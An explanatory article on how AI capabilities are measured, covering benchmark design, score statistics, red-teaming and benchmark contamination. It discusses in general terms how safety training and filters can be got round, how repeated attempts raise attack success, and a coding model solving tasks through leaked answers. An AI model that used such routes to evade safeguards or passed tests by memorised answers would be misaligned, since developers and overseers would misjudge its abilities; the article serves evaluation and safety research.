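# Measuring what AI systems can do with fixed tests and adversarial probing

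## What a capability evaluation claims, and two ways to test the claim

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Most such tests now concern large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write software or operate other programs. No one specifies such a model's skills in advance. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that researchers cannot easily predict which tasks a model will manage, so they have to test it once it exists. Companies use the results to choose a model, and researchers use them to track the field's progress. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that tie company policy to the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

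Evaluators test AI systems in two main ways. They can give every system the same questions and score the answers by a rule set beforehand, or they can have people or other AI systems search for inputs that expose a hidden ability or a failure. A low score from the first method and an alarming discovery from the second can look contradictory, but they usually support different claims.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

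A capability is what a system can do under some reasonable set of conditions, while a propensity is what it tends to do in its ordinary behaviour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but produces poor allocations because it has a bias about age or gender. It can find the best allocations when those factors are absent. The failure comes from a propensity, so a better optimiser would not fix it.

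The two also behave differently as quantities. More of a capability never hurts, while a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system picks the $500 gamble and a timid one takes the $10, and both may be perfectly able to multiply. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues express this by multiplying two S-shaped curves that face opposite ways:

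P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the task goes well, a sets how sharply success falls off at those limits, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. As b_u goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1, leaving a standard capability curve, on which more is always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that many existing tests of tendencies mix up tendency and capability. When the questions vary in difficulty, a bad answer may reflect a tendency, a missing skill or a refusal. For their own experiments they wrote easy questions so that a lack of skill would not cause bad answers.

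Safeguards are measures a developer adds to keep people from using an ability the model has, mainly training the model to refuse certain requests and filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Their strength is how much effort it takes to get past them.

A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards and tendencies, but it is little evidence about its abilities. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), give several reasons to think that the usual safety training, which steers the model using human preferences between outputs, leaves the underlying abilities in place. This training is short compared with the training before it, and the common algorithms penalise large departures from the original model. A little further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get round it. An output filter even more clearly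 leaves the ability in place, because it acts on text that the model has already produced. Harding and Sharadin say that such a filter "masks" the ability, much as bubble wrap around a vase stops a person from breaking that vase without removing their ability to break vases. Whether the mask matters depends on who might get hold of the model, because the filter applies to a customer on a website but not to a thief with a copy of the model.

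The opposite mistake is to confuse compliance with ability. In 2023, Zou and colleagues proposed counting an attack on a model's safeguards as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. A high score on that measure shows weak safeguards, but the model's instructions for building an explosive, for example, may still be nonsense.

### Fixed tests and adversarial probing

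A fixed test, or static benchmark, is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that its designers choose before they see the system and apply in the same way to every system. In adversarial probing, usually called red-teaming, a tester chooses each new input based on the system's earlier answers. A fixed test normally yields an average over all its items, while probing yields the best or worst case the tester found, depending on whether the tester was looking for capabilities or failures.

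Benchmarks stay the same, so their results can be compared between models and over time. They take little human labour to run, though often a lot to write. A red team can tailor its inputs to the particular system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as red teaming's key advantage, since worst-case behaviour may appear only on inputs that no standard test includes. A fixed test contains only what its writers thought of, and Microsoft's AI red team notes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that a safety benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined. When the team considered that new models might be more persuasive than older chatbots, it therefore worked out for itself how someone could weaponise such a model.

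These differences do not always occur together, so the label on a result may not fully describe how it was produced. Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets users put their own questions to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. Its inputs are not fixed, but its result is an aggregate over many votes. An evaluator can also run one fixed question fifty times and report the best answer, which turns a benchmark item into a small search.

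"Red-teaming" is a particularly loose label. It began in military war games, where a red team played the enemy, and was later adopted in computer security, where it means imitating an attacker against a specific network. In a 2025 post about its December 2024 workshop, CSET reports that AI red-teaming has no agreed best practices, and that the line between it and capability elicitation, meaning tests that try to bring out what a system can do, is especially unclear. People use the two terms interchangeably, and some practitioners do not accept that red-teaming has to be adversarial. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a definition from a 2023 US executive order that covers ability, tendency and safeguards together, since it includes vulnerabilities, harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

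Suppose a red team spends a week trying to get a working attack program out of a chatbot and fails. Either the safeguards held or the model cannot write the program, and those call for very different decisions. For exercises that target safeguards, CSET suggests testing an unguarded version of the same model alongside the guarded one. If the unguarded model writes the program and the guarded one does not, the safeguards held against these testers. If neither model writes it, the testers have learned nothing about the safeguards.

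### Four claims and the evidence for each

Evaluators make roughly four kinds of claim: that a system can do X, that it cannot, that it does X more often than another system, and that it does X efficiently.

The claim that a system "can" do something is the easiest to support. It means that the system succeeds under some reasonable set of conditions, so one genuine success under such conditions proves it. An apparent success may be false because the grader (the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts) made a mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, quantifies how the risk of a false success affects the evidence. If a procedure produces a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, or twentyfold when ε is 5%. This is an upper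 limit because it assumes that the procedure would reliably find the behaviour in a capable model.

Saying that a model "cannot" do something is a claim about every reasonable set of conditions, and nobody can test them all. The only available evidence is a failed search, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign has a 90% chance of eliciting harmful output from a risky model and a 10% chance of eliciting it from an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is risky fall ninefold. If it had a 90% chance of success against either kind of model, its failure would provide no evidence about which kind was tested. A test of 520 fixed prompts provides little evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. Even if every answer is harmless, the odds of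 the higher rate fall only to 0.77 of what they were. Evaluators can defend the narrower claim that the model did not succeed when particular people tried particular things. That claim should specify the effort behind the search, which evaluators call elicitation and which includes the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training.

Showing that something happens "more often" takes two rates, since a single success isn't enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. Studies of attacks on AI systems fail the first condition when they compare the success rate of single attempts with the rate for the best of many, much as a medical study would if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival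 on the old one. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that even a clean average treats all questions as equally informative about ability. A statistical model that gives more weight to the questions that best separate strong systems from weak ones can assign different abilities to two systems with the same percentage correct.

Researchers disagree about whether both systems should get the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions can handicap one model and suit another, and that a fair comparison of abilities requires finding the conditions in which each model does best. This seems right for the claim "A is more able than B", but wrong for "A does X more often than B in this product", because the product's conditions are part of that claim. But if a team spends a week tuning prompts for model A and an hour for model B, the difference in scores may come only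 from the difference in effort.

Judging whether a system did a task "efficiently" requires a success, a count of what the system used to achieve it, and a reference amount, such as what a person would need. Choosing what to count is difficult. Response time is informative about a human test-taker, but Jo and Wilson note that a language model's response time mostly reflects hardware, server load and the network. Actions taken or computation used are better candidates.

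### What "able" means

A single success shows that a system "can" do a task only in a weak sense of the word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the stricter view that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a system has a capacity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives an example of each case, since a student may pass by cheating or may know the material but fail from nerves.

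Harding and Sharadin start from what they take to be practitioners' working assumption, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions (prompt, settings, surrounding software). This allows for the nervous student, who may succeed under better conditions, but it does not rule out the cheat. They therefore require that, under some conditions, the model reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to do X. "Trying" means only that being directed at X is the best explanation of the output. Their behavioural check for trying is that the output should change when the task changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

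Their example is the sum 23 + 34, which a model answers with 57. If the model is adding, it will answer 58 when 23 is changed to 24, and it will still answer 57 when "plus" replaces the symbol. If the prompt had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would be correct but would stay at 57 when 23 became 24, so the model would not be adding. If the prompt had instead told it to output a random whole number from 50 to 60, it would be correct one time in eleven, and its answer would probably change when someone reworded the question. A grader who sees only a final answer of 57 would mark all three cases correct, although only the first is evidence of addition.

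The account is also useful when a model refuses to answer some questions. Suppose a model receives 100 sums, declines to answer 60 of them and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its plain accuracy is 38%. Under the protocol that Harding and Sharadin propose, the evaluator excludes the refusals, finds success in 38 of 40 attempts, or 95%, and concludes that the model can add, although it often declines to. They warn that this conclusion gets weaker as the range of attempted questions narrows. If the 60 declined sums were all the long ones, for example, the 95% would describe only short addition.

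The account does not settle every case. The wording check does not help with tasks like translation, where any change to the text changes the task. Harding and Sharadin raise a harder case against their own account, in which safety training is so thorough that no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. As a possible repair, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that the model have a practically available action that would lead to the result, where availability depends on how probable the action is. This is probably the right move for evaluators, since outputs are what they can observe, but it leaves open how probable the action must be.

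There is no single success rate at which a model counts as having a capability. Harding and Sharadin argue that the threshold depends on the capability. An occasional correct sum isn't enough to credit a model with arithmetic, but any situation in which it produces hate speech may be a concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of solving a given task. Below the first, which is tiny, success is practically impossible, and above the second the model solves the task reliably. The gap between them can be wide.

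### A 2% success rate, seen from both sides

A system that succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts would score 2% on a fixed test with one attempt per item. Most readers would conclude that the system cannot really do the task.

A tester who keeps trying sees something else. Each attempt fails with probability 0.98, so all of k attempts fail with probability 0.98^k. In general, a system with success rate p succeeds at least once in k independent attempts with probability

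1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at p = 2% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 15 | about 26% |
| 35 | about 51% |
| 100 | about 87% |

The developer who reports 2% and the tester who reports a success after an afternoon's work can both be correct about the same system. Which number matters depends on the use. The 2% is more relevant to someone who needs the task done right the first time. If the task is an attack that the attacker can repeat for free until it works, the bottom row is more relevant.

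The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue in real testing. An average success rate of 2% over 100 items could mean that every item is solved on 2% of attempts, or that two items are always solved and the other 98 never are. In the second case, a hundred attempts per item still solve only two items. When items differ, the formula gives an upper limit on the share that repeated attempts will solve. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts while varying the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. The average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the distribution of success rates across prompts changed a great deal. A skilled tester does better than the formula predicts, because learning from each failure raises p.

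Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, 100 attempts by a system with no ability will produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time. When a success comes out of a long search, evaluators should check the answer itself and preferably see whether the system can succeed again.

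## Building a fixed test and stating its uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how good language models are at chemistry. The evaluator cannot ask every chemistry question, so they ask a few hundred and use the percentage of correct answers to estimate the ability. The questions may represent chemistry badly, and only careful construction can prevent this. Even well-chosen questions are a sample, so a different few hundred would have produced a somewhat different score, and the evaluator can calculate roughly how much scores would vary from one sample to another.

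Official guidance on this work is new and partly unfinished. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, published its own best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. *Automated Evaluation* builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft version. It explains how to choose and run existing tests, but not how to build new ones.

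The best evidence on how researchers build tests is *Measuring what Matters*, a review of published benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. The experts assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. The review's percentages are somewhat rough, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review.

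### Defining the ability and choosing items

The evaluator first has to define the ability precisely enough that someone else could tell whether a given question belongs in the test. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had an uncontested definition. "Reasoning", the most common target, is a typical example of an ability that is hard to define.

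A good definition also identifies the other skills an item requires. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is meant to test multi-step reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the side skills separately or removing the need for them, for example by letting the model answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular structured format, which can make a model fail items it could otherwise answer correctly.

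The items should then represent the whole range of tasks that the definition covers. An evaluator can divide the range into parts, decide how much weight to give each part, and draw or write items for it. Only 17% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and at least 27% relied partly or wholly on whatever data was easy to get. Such data can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for a request in plain English.

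### Holding items out

Evaluators keep some or all items private so that developers cannot train on them. A new example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale built it with the NIST centre that drafted AI 800-2, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts put together 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the answer could help someone make a useful material or a harmful one. The roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models also answered most questions that they had identified as potentially dual-use, a finding about their tendencies and safeguards.

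Scale's research lead said the team also wanted to study how much a novice could gain from using a model. An accuracy score is only indirect evidence of that gain. To measure it directly, researchers would have to compare how novices perform a task with and without the model, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats as a separate kind of study. Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are good. NIST is trying a shared version of this arrangement. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme, begun in July 2026, in which specialists submit data and NIST runs developers' models on it without releasing it for training.

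Evaluators also need to set aside some items that they don't use to choose their prompts. Someone who tries twenty prompts on a set of questions and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in eliciting a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. This can make the result much less precise. A 300-item test would keep only about 75 items for the reported score, which doubles the margin of error. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more.

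### The grader and the harness

Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer, 17% used a language model as a judge and 13% used human ratings. Exact matching takes little effort and is consistent, but it only works for questions with one short right answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading can lead evaluators to test abilities that are easy to score by machine instead of the ones they care about. It recommends giving a model judge a detailed marking scheme and comparing its grades with human grades on a representative sample of answers.

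That comparison should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Suppose a judge rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 62% of the time scores 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.10, or 62.7%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A model with a true rate of 90% scores 86.5%, and one with a true rate of 30% scores 35.5%, so the judge's errors shrink a 60-point gap to 51 points. Adding more items does not correct this.

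The harness is the software around a model that sets its instructions, tools and memory during a test. The network separates the harness from grading. Graders and marking schemes should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the test is meant to measure each model's best performance, as Harding and Sharadin also argue.

Fixing the harness also includes fixing how the model is hosted, which is easy to overlook. Two companies that host the same model may set different limits on input length, or one may store the model's internal numbers at lower precision, and these differences can noticeably change what the model can do. The network therefore advises evaluators to record the provider, model version and settings, and to keep the full logs. It also suggests starting with small runs, because someone who reads ten failed answers may easily spot a bug, such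 as a badly formatted prompt, that doesn't show in the average score.

### The margin of error of a score

Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The basic calculation is short. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above it. For a model that gets 62% of 300 items right, p(1 − p) is 0.2356. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The margin is 1.96 times that, about 5.5 points, so the interval runs from 56.5% to 67.5%.

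Because n is under the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items. The best DualChem score, 67% on 600 questions, would have a margin of about 3.8 points if the questions were independent. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, gives margins of 1.8 points for a score of 86.4% on 1,273 biology questions and 4.2 points for a score of 76.5% on 408 chemistry questions, both from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The formula fails when scores are near 0% or 100%. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets all 300 items right, even though the model could still get the next one wrong.

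The interval estimates the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar questions, treating the 300 items as a random draw from that supply (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). NIST's report AI 800-3 calls this quantity generalised accuracy and separates it from accuracy on the particular items in the benchmark, which needs a different calculation. If only these 300 items matter, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers on different occasions.

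Most readers of a benchmark care about the wider supply of possible test items, and for them the 5.5 points probably understate the uncertainty. If the evaluator took the items from wherever was convenient, the formula accounts for chance in which items were picked but not for bias in their source.

### Items that come in groups

The formula also assumes that each item provides separate evidence. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, or one problem translated into ten languages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong.

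To allow for this, evaluators can use clustered standard errors. For every pair of items in the same group, they multiply the two deviations from the average score and add the result to the variance. If each group has m items and the scores of any two items in a group have correlation ρ, the ordinary standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor is 1 when there is no correlation and √m when correlation is perfect, in which case each group counts as one item. Suppose the 300 items are five questions on each of 60 passages. The margin grows from 5.5 points to about 9.5 if ρ is 0.5, and to 12.3 if ρ is 1.

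Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was nearly twice as large. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger, so evaluators cannot guess the correction from the format. The correction is also likely to matter for *ChemInsight* (2026), which has 203 chemistry questions in 50 bundles of related and increasingly difficult steps. At a score of 50%, 203 independent questions would give a margin of error of about 7 points, and 50 would give about 14. The correct margin is probably between the two.

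These mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical reported standard errors are 40–60% too small. If that were true of the 300-item test, the real margin of error would be 9 to 14 points.

### Running each item more than once

Most language models generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same items gives a different score. *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models' scores.

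Running each item several times reduces this part of the uncertainty, but not the part that comes from having only 300 items. Miller works out an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Writing 900 more questions and asking all 1,200 once would take as many runs as asking 300 questions four times, but would reduce the variance by three quarters. Repeats make sense mainly when new items are expensive, as when PhD chemists write them.

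The evaluator should average the repeats for each item before calculating the standard error. Treating 300 items with four answers each as 1,200 independent results also ignores the grouping of answers by item.

Miller advises against reducing variation between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, unless the evaluator wants to study the low setting itself. At zero temperature, a model that would have answered a true/false question correctly 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would have been correct 40% of the time always gets it wrong. This can change the average score. Repeating the test can average out variation between runs, but zero temperature turns it into variation between questions, which repetition doesn't reduce. Some randomness usually remains even at zero temperature, because providers process requests in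 batches, which slightly changes the calculations.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Once each item has several runs, the evaluator must decide how to combine them. The average across runs is the natural estimate of how often the model succeeds. Another common measure, pass@k, counts an item as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. A stricter measure, often written pass^k, requires all k tries to succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

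The gap between the two depends on how the successes are distributed over the items. Both systems in this table have an average success rate of 62%:

| System | One try | At least one of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every item on 62% of tries | 62% | 99% | 9% |
| Always solves 62% of items, never the rest | 62% | 62% | 62% |

An evaluator can estimate both measures by running each item N times, where N is larger than k. If c of those runs succeed, the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes is C(c, k)/C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. With six successes in ten runs and k = 3, that share is 20/120, or 17%. The share with at least one success is 1 − C(4, 3)/C(10, 3), or 97%. The evaluator then averages each share over all items.

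If a programmer can test five candidate programs and keep whichever works, pass@5 is a fair measure. For an assistant that books travel every day without supervision, the strict measure is much closer to what the customer cares about. A score is close to meaningless without its k, since the developer of the first system in the table could advertise anything from 9% to 99%.

### Comparing two models

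Suppose model A gets 62% of 300 items right and model B gets 56%. Their separate intervals are 56.5–67.5% and 50.4–61.6%, which overlap. Many readers would conclude that the test cannot tell them apart. But both models answered the same items, and the evaluator can use that. Suppose the results were as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 46 |
| A wrong | 28 | 86 |

The models had the same result on 226 items, which give no reason to prefer either. The comparison depends on the other 74, which A won by 46 to 28. The standard error of the 6-point difference is

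√(((46 + 28)/300 − 0.06²)/300) = 2.8 points

so the 95% interval is 6 ± 5.6 points and just excludes zero. Had the evaluator treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of items, the margin would have been 7.9 points. Miller calls the improvement "free", because it needs no extra runs. It depends on the models finding the same items hard, which is usually the case. The evaluator does need item-by-item results for both models, which is a good reason to publish them.

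Evaluators can use the same reasoning to work out how large a test they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between models that disagree this often, they would need about 2,100 items. Comparing every pair of models on a leaderboard also produces false positives. Thirty models make 435 pairs, and if all thirty were equally good, about 22 pairs would still differ "significantly" at the 5% level.

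### Making a test cheaper

Running thousands of items is expensive, especially when developers want to check a model every week during training. Running a random subset saves money but makes the score less precise. With 30 items, the margin of error on a score of 62% is about 17 points.

A better way to cut is to ask only questions that tell the evaluator something. An easy item says little about a strong model, which will almost certainly get it right, and a very hard one says little about a weak model. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this precise. Its standard two-parameter form gives the probability that a system answers an item correctly:

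P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When θ equals b, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a sets how sharply that chance changes with ability. If θ is one unit above b, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. Evaluators estimate a and b for each item from the results of many earlier models, usually on a scale where those models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

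How much an answer would narrow the estimate of θ is called the item's information, and it equals a²P(1 − P). It is highest for sharp items whose difficulty matches the system's ability. An adaptive test repeatedly asks the item with the most information at the current estimate. Take a bank of five items and a new model about which nothing is known, so that the estimate starts at 0:

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.49 | At θ = −0.49 |
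|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| W | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.56 | used | used |
| X | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Y | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Z | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The test starts with W. A correct answer raises the estimate of θ to about 0.49, where the harder item Y gives the most information, so Y comes next. A wrong answer lowers the estimate to −0.49, and the easy item V comes next. If the model gets W right and then Y wrong, the estimate falls to about 0.34. Item Z discriminates most strongly of all the items in the bank, but it is useless here because it is far too hard. The test stops after a set number of items or when the standard error of θ is small enough. The standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

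An adaptive test is still a fixed test, even though its items depend on earlier answers, as they do in red-teaming. The designers set the item bank, the item parameters and the selection rule in advance, and the rule selects items to make the estimate precise rather than to find failures.

The main evidence on capabilities comes from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers estimated item parameters from 102 models on six common benchmarks, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points in each model's training. To check validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten items, the adaptive test's predictions were off by 10 places on average, compared with 20 for plain accuracy on ten random items. With 500 items, the figures were 8.3 and 9.1, so most of the advantage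 was gone. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the adaptive method gave more valid and steadier results with a fiftieth of the items. Using the same ability estimate with randomly chosen items preserved much of the gain in validity but lost most of the gain in steadiness.

The largest study of this kind on safety tests is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which used answers from 192 models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones, and cost 97–99% less to run than the full test. A separate study, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), also found that adaptive testing works on safety benchmarks.

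These benchmarks measure safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth. Here θ mostly describes what a model tends to do, and a higher value is not always better. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three dimensions to describe the results, so they advise against a single averaged safety score. The study is good evidence that the selection method works, but weaker evidence about how few items a test of chemistry or programming would need.

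### What short tests lose

Ten items cannot give a precise measurement, however well the evaluator chooses them. Suppose all ten have a discrimination of 2 and exactly match the model's ability. Each provides one unit of information, so the standard error is 1/√10, or 0.32, and the 95% margin is about 0.6 of a standard deviation of ability. That is enough to separate a strong model from a middling one, but not to rank close competitors. Hofmann and colleagues tried ending the test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. On one benchmark, this took about 20 items early in a model's training and over 80 midway through it.

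Adaptive selection also quickly loses its advantage over random selection as the number of items grows. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 50 random items estimated the full score at least as well as 50 adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run a few hundred items may be better off with a random sample, which needs no statistical model and covers the subject more evenly.

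These methods reduce the work of testing only after someone has estimated the item parameters. Testing 192 models on 5,255 items takes up to a million answers, which is reasonable for a benchmark that many people will use but not for a new one. Even then, the estimates can be poor. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used one half to pick the 25 AdvBench items that best discriminated between models, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. A correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

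New models are the hardest to measure this way, and they are usually the ones evaluators most want to test. If no earlier model solved any of a group of items, the method gives all of them the same maximum difficulty, although some may be far harder than others. A model stronger than all its predecessors quickly reaches these items, and Hofmann and colleagues explain that the test can then no longer distinguish between levels of ability. They recommend updating the item parameters regularly, which still requires running the long test on new models.

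## Checking a fixed test for leaks, faulty items and cheating

A test score's margin of error accounts for chance, but not for items whose answers the model saw in training, items with a wrong answer key, or items the model passed by breaking the rules. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't help, because they have the same faults. Between February and July 2026, evaluators found such faults in several of the best-known programming and mathematics tests, and some were larger than the score gaps between competing models.

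### Leaked items

Contamination means test items or their answers are in a model's training data or somewhere the model can look them up. It happens easily because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, and many test designers take their items from the same sources.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, is a well-documented case. Software engineers had filtered the tasks from an older, larger collection. Each task comes from one of 12 public software projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed it. The grader then runs tests that came with the human fix. The model cannot see these tests, but the descriptions and fixes are all online.

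OpenAI first noticed signs of a leak when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter with a specific name that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. Success on an item that nobody could solve from the information given is one of the clearest signs of a leak.

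OpenAI then used adversarial probing to check the fixed test, which is a good use of the method. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to vary its approach. One judge model rated how much each response revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away the solution itself. All three models could reproduce material from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification code, reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word.

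Reciting a test item proves that a model has seen it, but the model may also have seen items it can't recite. Recitation also doesn't measure how much the leak raised the score. Suppose a model could solve 60% of the items without having seen them, but has memorised a fifth of them. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. An evaluator could look for this 8-point gap by comparing scores on 300 public items and 300 held-out items of equal difficulty, but the margin of error would be about 7.7 points, so the gap would be barely detectable.

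Another check is to reword the items or change their numbers, so that a memorised answer no longer fits. But a drop in the score after rewording is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because edits can be chosen to make a particular model fail. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) found small edits to MMLU questions that made one chosen model fail while two others still answered correctly, and these edits could change the models' ranking. The study used three small models and only 285 questions. When the search for edits did not target one model, the average drops in accuracy rarely differed by more than 5 points between models. Whoever rewords the items should therefore do it without seeing any model's answers.

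Preventing leaks takes less work than detecting them. OpenAI recommends putting test files behind a password and filtering training data for canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that designers put in test files so that developers can find those files in the training data and remove them.

### Training on look-alike tasks

Keeping items private protects against memorisation, but not against training on very many similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how such training can work for the two earlier tests in its series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In these tests, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The official scores come from private tasks, each different from the others and from anything on the web.

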